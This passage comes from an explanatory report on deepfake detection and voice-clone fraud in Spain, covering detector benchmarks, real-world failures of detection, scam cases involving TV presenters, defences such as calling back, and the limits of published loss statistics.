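The commercial detectors in that test date from December 2024. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 newer and older detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 fake and 21 genuine. It treated a score above 50% as a verdict of fake. The table shows all five commercial services, the general-purpose AI model that made the best decisions overall, and the open detector with the highest AUC.

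| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 | 98% |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 | 89% |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 | 92% |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 | 90% |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 | 70% |
| Gemini (general-purpose) | 52% | 1 of 21 | 70% |
| DRCT (open) | 35% | 2 of 21 | 87% |

With only 21 genuine images, the false-alarm counts are a rough guide. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine image in ten would still have about an 11% chance of flagging none of the 21.

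The large differences in the share of fakes caught matter for any service that combines engines. A service that required Neural Defend and Hive to agree would catch at most the 30% of these fakes that Hive detects. If it accepted a flag from either one, it would catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag the same three genuine images as Neural Defend alone. TruthScan and Hive usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine images, as their AUC shows, but the 50% threshold was too high for them here. A lower threshold would catch more fakes, so customers need to see the scores as well as the verdicts. Telefónica doesn't say whether TU VerifAI provides scores, verdicts or both.

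The most recent test is also relevant to the 2021 plug-in. For *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues collected more than 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and made further fakes with 26 generation methods. The accuracy of LAA-Net, a 2024 detector, fell from 99% on standard test data to 69% on the collected clips.

One of the detectors they examined was XceptionNet trained on FaceForensics++, the same network and training data as one of the plug-in's four methods. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 58.6% when they added watermarks, and to 48.7% when they added the scrolling viewer comments common on Chinese video sites. The researchers also found that face swaps were easiest to detect when the software had generated only the face. Accuracy was 93.7% for DeepFaceLab, which does this, but 79.3% for FaceDancer, which redraws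 the face and background together. Two of the plug-in's other methods detect the join between a swapped face and its background, and a swap like FaceDancer's doesn't leave one.

The scrolling comments also show that engines can fail together, in which case adding a second one does little to help. They lowered the scores of all four detectors trained on FaceForensics++ from between 71% and 85% to between 35% and 53%. Chandra and colleagues found a similar weakness in audio. Even after retraining, detectors were about 18 points less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes.

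Retouching causes a different problem for identity checks. In tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues, heavy skin smoothing raised one detector's false alarms from 27.1% to 39.3% of genuine images, while heavy face brightening raised the share of fakes it missed from 21.7% to 35.0%. A bank can avoid some of this by taking the picture in its own app, without filters or repeated compression, but not if the customer submits a photograph they have already edited. If the customer used an AI beauty filter, TU VerifAI could correctly report that AI had altered the image, even though the person in it was who they claimed to be.

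## Alonso's demonstrations and warnings about fraud and disinformation

Alonso's best-documented public appearance on this subject is his 2021 OpenEXPO talk, where he showed a tool for detecting fakes. It is unclear whose face or voice, if anyone's, he has copied in front of an audience. The first question in an undated Linux Adictos interview, *Chema Alonso answers us exclusively for LxA*, begins with the names of three Spanish television presenters, Pablo Motos, Jordi Évole and Mamen Mendizábal. This fits his reputation as a television hacker but doesn't show that he demonstrated a deepfake to any of them.

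### Alonso's recorded views

The closest thing to a warning about fraud from Alonso is his 2021 remark that deepfakes could contribute to a rise in cyberattacks. The remark is broad enough to cover both a cloned voice on the telephone and a swapped face in a bank's identity check, and he didn't rank such threats.

There is even less on disinformation. HWLibre's article on the talk includes concerns about hoaxes, but they are in the writer's words and may not be Alonso's. The article does credit him with the call for image forensics and biological checks.

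Since he joined Cloudflare in August 2025, his public comments on AI have focused on attacks against software. SecuritySenses' *AI Agents Now Rank With the Top 3 Hacking Teams* presents a podcast in which he discussed AI agents that enter capture-the-flag contests, where teams compete to break into deliberately vulnerable systems. In November 2026 he said that AI can exploit vulnerabilities "with a single prompt", as Venegas (2026) reported for the technology magazine Computer Hoy. This focus probably reflects his employer's business more than any change of mind about deepfakes.

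### How a cloned-voice scam works

In a case from León, in north-western Spain, criminals telephoned a woman using an AI imitation of Pablo Motos's voice, according to apd.cat's *An AI vishing scam impersonated Pablo Motos* (2026). A potential victim of "vishing", or fraud by telephone call, would need to recognise that such a voice was fake.

The scammers first needed a recording of Motos's voice. He presents the television show "El Hormiguero", so anyone can collect hours of his speech, far more than a modern voice cloner requires. Their pretext was a gift card that the woman had supposedly won from the programme. This gave a famous stranger a reason to call her and made the call pleasant enough that she might not question it.

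The scammers used the familiar voice to make the prize believable. The recipient became suspicious, hung up and called 017, Spain's cybersecurity helpline. If she had stayed on the line, the scammers would have had to ask for something they could use, such as a payment or her bank details. That request is the most reliable warning sign, because a scam can't make money without it, however good the voice is.

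Scammers who imitate a relative follow the same steps with a different pretext, usually an emergency. They can reuse a clone of Motos for thousands of calls because it works on anyone who watches television. A clone of someone's daughter works only on the few people who know her, and the scammers have to find out who those people are and how to reach them. But these victims are frightened and have a strong reason to pay quickly.

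In June 2025 the presenter Manu Sánchez complained on the Spanish channel Antena 3 that someone had cloned his voice to promote a fraud. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Used to Defraud by Cloning Spanish TV Presenter’s Identity* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, lists press reports of a fake video and of his "deep anger", and notes that he called for regulation. The OECD classes the case as actual harm, but it counts the fraudulent use of his voice as harm in itself, so the classification doesn't establish that anyone lost money.

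The method was already common. A year earlier, DFRLab's *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024) described hundreds of advertisements that used fake interviews with politicians and technology entrepreneurs, including one with an altered recording of Elon Musk. The ads promoted dubious cryptocurrency platforms and investments in nonexistent government projects, and targeted thousands of users of Meta's social networks in Europe and Latin America. The scammers relied on a government's authority as well as on faked voices, and a viewer who knew nothing about deepfakes could still check whether the project was listed on an official website.

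Both Spanish cases support the general warning that deepfakes would be used to attack ordinary people. They can't show how common such attacks are, because the press is much more likely to report a scam involving a celebrity.

### Which step each defence stops

Television presenters can't keep recordings of their voices from scammers, and hardly anyone else can either, because cloning a voice takes a few seconds of speech, according to Gómez García. This makes it hard to stop a scam at the first step, when scammers obtain the recordings.

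Alonso's two technical checks apply later, when the victim is deciding whether to believe what they see. They suit the Sánchez video better than the Motos call. A platform can analyse an advertisement before showing it to anyone, so one analysis protects every user. A telephone call has no picture, so neither the facial check nor the pulse check can be used. An audio detector could replace them, but it would have the weaknesses on compressed and unfamiliar speech described earlier.

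Some banks teach customers to do a version of this by eye. CaixaBank, a large Spanish bank, advises them to be suspicious if the body looks out of proportion to the face or the person blinks too little. Odd proportions may still expose a careless face swap, but infrequent blinking was already an outdated sign in 2021. Even Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist whom many consider among the world's best at identifying fake videos, can no longer identify them, according to Pastor (2026), in *El mayor experto del mundo en identificar deepfakes tiene un gran problema*. A customer who checks a fake video against a list of visual flaws and finds none may take it for real.

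Hanging up and contacting the person through another channel is a better defence. It interrupts the scam before the victim pays, and it works equally well against a poor clone and a perfect one because the victim no longer has to judge the voice. *Las estafas con IA ya clonan la voz de tus familiares* (Espejo, 2026) gives this as its main recommendation for calls from a supposed relative. There is no record of Alonso proposing it in the OpenEXPO talk, which was about detection.

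It can still fail in several ways:

- The victim calls a number that the scammer supplied.
- The real person doesn't answer, and the victim decides that the emergency can't wait.
- The scammer has taken over the person's messaging account and replies from it.
- The victim switches to a video call with the same caller and trusts the face. Magallon (2025) notes that scammers now try to impersonate people's voices or images in real time.

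Most people cannot call Pablo Motos either, so someone who receives a call like the one in León has to contact the programme or a helpline instead, as the woman did. With an advertisement there is no one to call back, so the only useful check is on the investment itself.

### What the loss figures measure

Official statistics would be the best test of how serious this kind of fraud has become, but there appears to be no official figure for losses to synthetic voices or faces in Spain. In slides on AI fraud from 2026, the Banco de España, the country's central bank, gives four numbers taken from the blog of DeepStrike, a security company:

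| Figure on the slide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 8 million deepfakes in 2025 | What counts as a deepfake, and how many were used to deceive |
| Fraud up by more than 3,000% in 2023 | The number of cases before the rise |
| Average loss of $500,000 per incident | Whether the victims were companies or individuals |
| Human detection rate of 24.5% | How often people mistook genuine files for fakes |

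The first number is about 84 times the 95,000 deepfake videos that Telefónica's trade-fair slides gave for 2023. Most of that gap may come from the definition. The central bank's slides define deepfakes as any video, image or audio created or modified with AI, and they list medicine and cinema among the legitimate uses.

A rise of 3,000% means 31 times as many cases, which could be an increase from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The average loss is also hard to interpret. If one company lost $5 million and nine households lost $500 each, the average would be just over $500,000, about a thousand times what each household lost. Companies are among the targets. ISMS Forum, a Spanish information-security association, includes an attempted scam against the advertising group WPP in its collection of deepfake cases.

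The detection rate of 24.5% is well below the 50% that someone would achieve by tossing a coin, which suggests that people usually assume a file is genuine. That assumption is sensible in daily life, where most files are genuine, but scammers rely on it.

Even a complete count of telephone fraud would leave the share that used AI uncertain, because victims often can't tell whether the voice was a clone, a human impressionist or a stranger on a bad line. Unless somebody recorded the call, the police can't tell either.

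### Political deception

It is also unclear how much political disinformation depends on deepfakes and how much on simpler edits, such as cutting a sentence short or putting a false date on an old video. The UC3M study of viral disinformation in Spain can't resolve this because it covered only content made with AI. Collections of notable cases, such as ISMS Forum's, which includes a fake video of Vladimir Putin, have the same limitation.

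The difference matters for the defences Alonso described. If someone posts a real video of a riot from 2015 and claims that it happened yesterday, forensic analysis of the image will find nothing wrong, and neither will a check for signs of a pulse in the people shown. A detector would correctly label the video genuine, but viewers who take that result as evidence for the caption would be misled. Tracing the video's origin would expose the deception, as it would with many deepfakes.

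Political synthetic media also isn't always meant to deceive. In an article on deepfakes, Magallon cites a Star Wars greeting that the White House posted on X in May 2025. It told the president's opponents, "You're not the Rebellion - you're the Empire." The post was propaganda, but viewers could tell without a detector that it didn't record a real event.

Fraud and disinformation can also overlap. CaixaBank gives the example of a fake video of a chief executive announcing false news, which moves the company's share price. Whoever made it could profit without contacting any victims, and the investors who lost money might never learn they had been targeted.

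### Whether demonstrations help

The argument for demonstrating deepfakes in public is that people can't guard against something they don't know is possible. A viewer who has seen a presenter's voice copied in a minute has reason to doubt an unexpected call. The woman in the León case did become suspicious, which is consistent with this argument, but nothing indicates that a demonstration had prepared her, and a prize from a television programme she may never have entered is suspicious anyway.

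The Berkeley listening study showed that knowing about voice clones doesn't make people good at hearing them. A demonstration is therefore more likely to help if the audience learns what to do, such as calling back, than if they try to spot the difference. People who spot an easy fake on stage could even leave overconfident.

The argument against repeated warnings is that they teach people to doubt everything, including genuine recordings. García-Ull (2021), in *Deepfakes*, expected the technology to damage the credibility of digital media. That prediction is about deepfakes in general and isn't evidence of how demonstrations affect an audience. The effect is still plausible, because a politician caught on a genuine recording benefits if voters have learned that any voice can be faked.

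That distrust does less harm when people can check what they have heard. A parent who wrongly doubts a call from their daughter can ring her back and lose only a minute, but someone who wrongly doubts a recording of a minister has to rely on journalists or fact-checkers, whom they may also have learned to distrust. This makes demonstrations aimed at telephone fraud easier to defend than general warnings that nothing on a screen can be believed.
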